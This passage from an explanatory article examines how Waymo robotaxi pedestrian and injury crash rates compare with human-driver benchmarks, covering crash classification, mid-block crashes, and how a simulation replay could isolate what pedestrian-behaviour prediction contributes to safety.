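In about half of the driverless crashes Jang examined, the car had no passengers, so fewer people could be injured. This affects the comparison of all injury crashes more than the comparison of pedestrian crashes, because the pedestrian is outside the car either way.

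Pedestrian crash counts can miss some effects of braking for pedestrians. Teoh and colleagues counted a crash as a pedestrian crash only if a pedestrian was hit, so if a robotaxi brakes for someone at the kerb and the car behind runs into it, the crash is counted as a rear-end crash. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, but there were 48% fewer of them than in the human benchmark. Needless braking therefore doesn't seem to have made rear-end injuries more common than among human drivers, though the reports don't show how often the cars braked needlessly without a crash.

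### Mid-block crashes and the role of prediction

Waymo's published totals don't separate mid-block crashes from other pedestrian crashes. The totals include only seven pedestrian crashes, so someone could read the federal report on each and try to classify its location. Dividing the human benchmark the same way would be harder, because agencies disagree on which crashes count as away from an intersection.

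Such a split would still be useful despite the small number of crashes. If half of the 93 expected crashes were mid-block and Waymo's cars had three there, the reduction would be about 94%, with an interval from roughly 81% to 99%. A further split by whether the pedestrian was hidden would be more useful for judging prediction, but police reports may not record that consistently.

Even a perfect count of mid-block crashes would not show how much prediction contributed to safety, because robotaxis differ from the average human-driven car in other ways too. They have sensors facing in every direction, generally keep to the speed limit, and have no driver who might be drunk or looking at a phone. In the Santa Monica calculations, small changes in speed, delay or braking reduced the impact speed from 22 mph to zero, and none of the calculations included a forecast of the girl's behaviour. A fleet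 with a poor predictor could therefore have a very low crash rate if it drove slowly and braked quickly.

A fleet might predict crossings well and still have more crashes than another because its cars drive faster or on more dangerous streets. Crash rates per mile also don't show how many pedestrians each fleet encountered near the kerb. When a good forecast makes a car slow down early and no crash follows, the encounter doesn't appear in the crash data.

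An operator could separate these effects by replaying recorded encounters in simulation. It would keep the same sensors, speed and brakes but replace the behavioural forecast with the assumption that everyone continues at their current velocity. The difference in collisions and needless braking would show what the forecast adds, provided the simulated pedestrians respond realistically when the car behaves differently.
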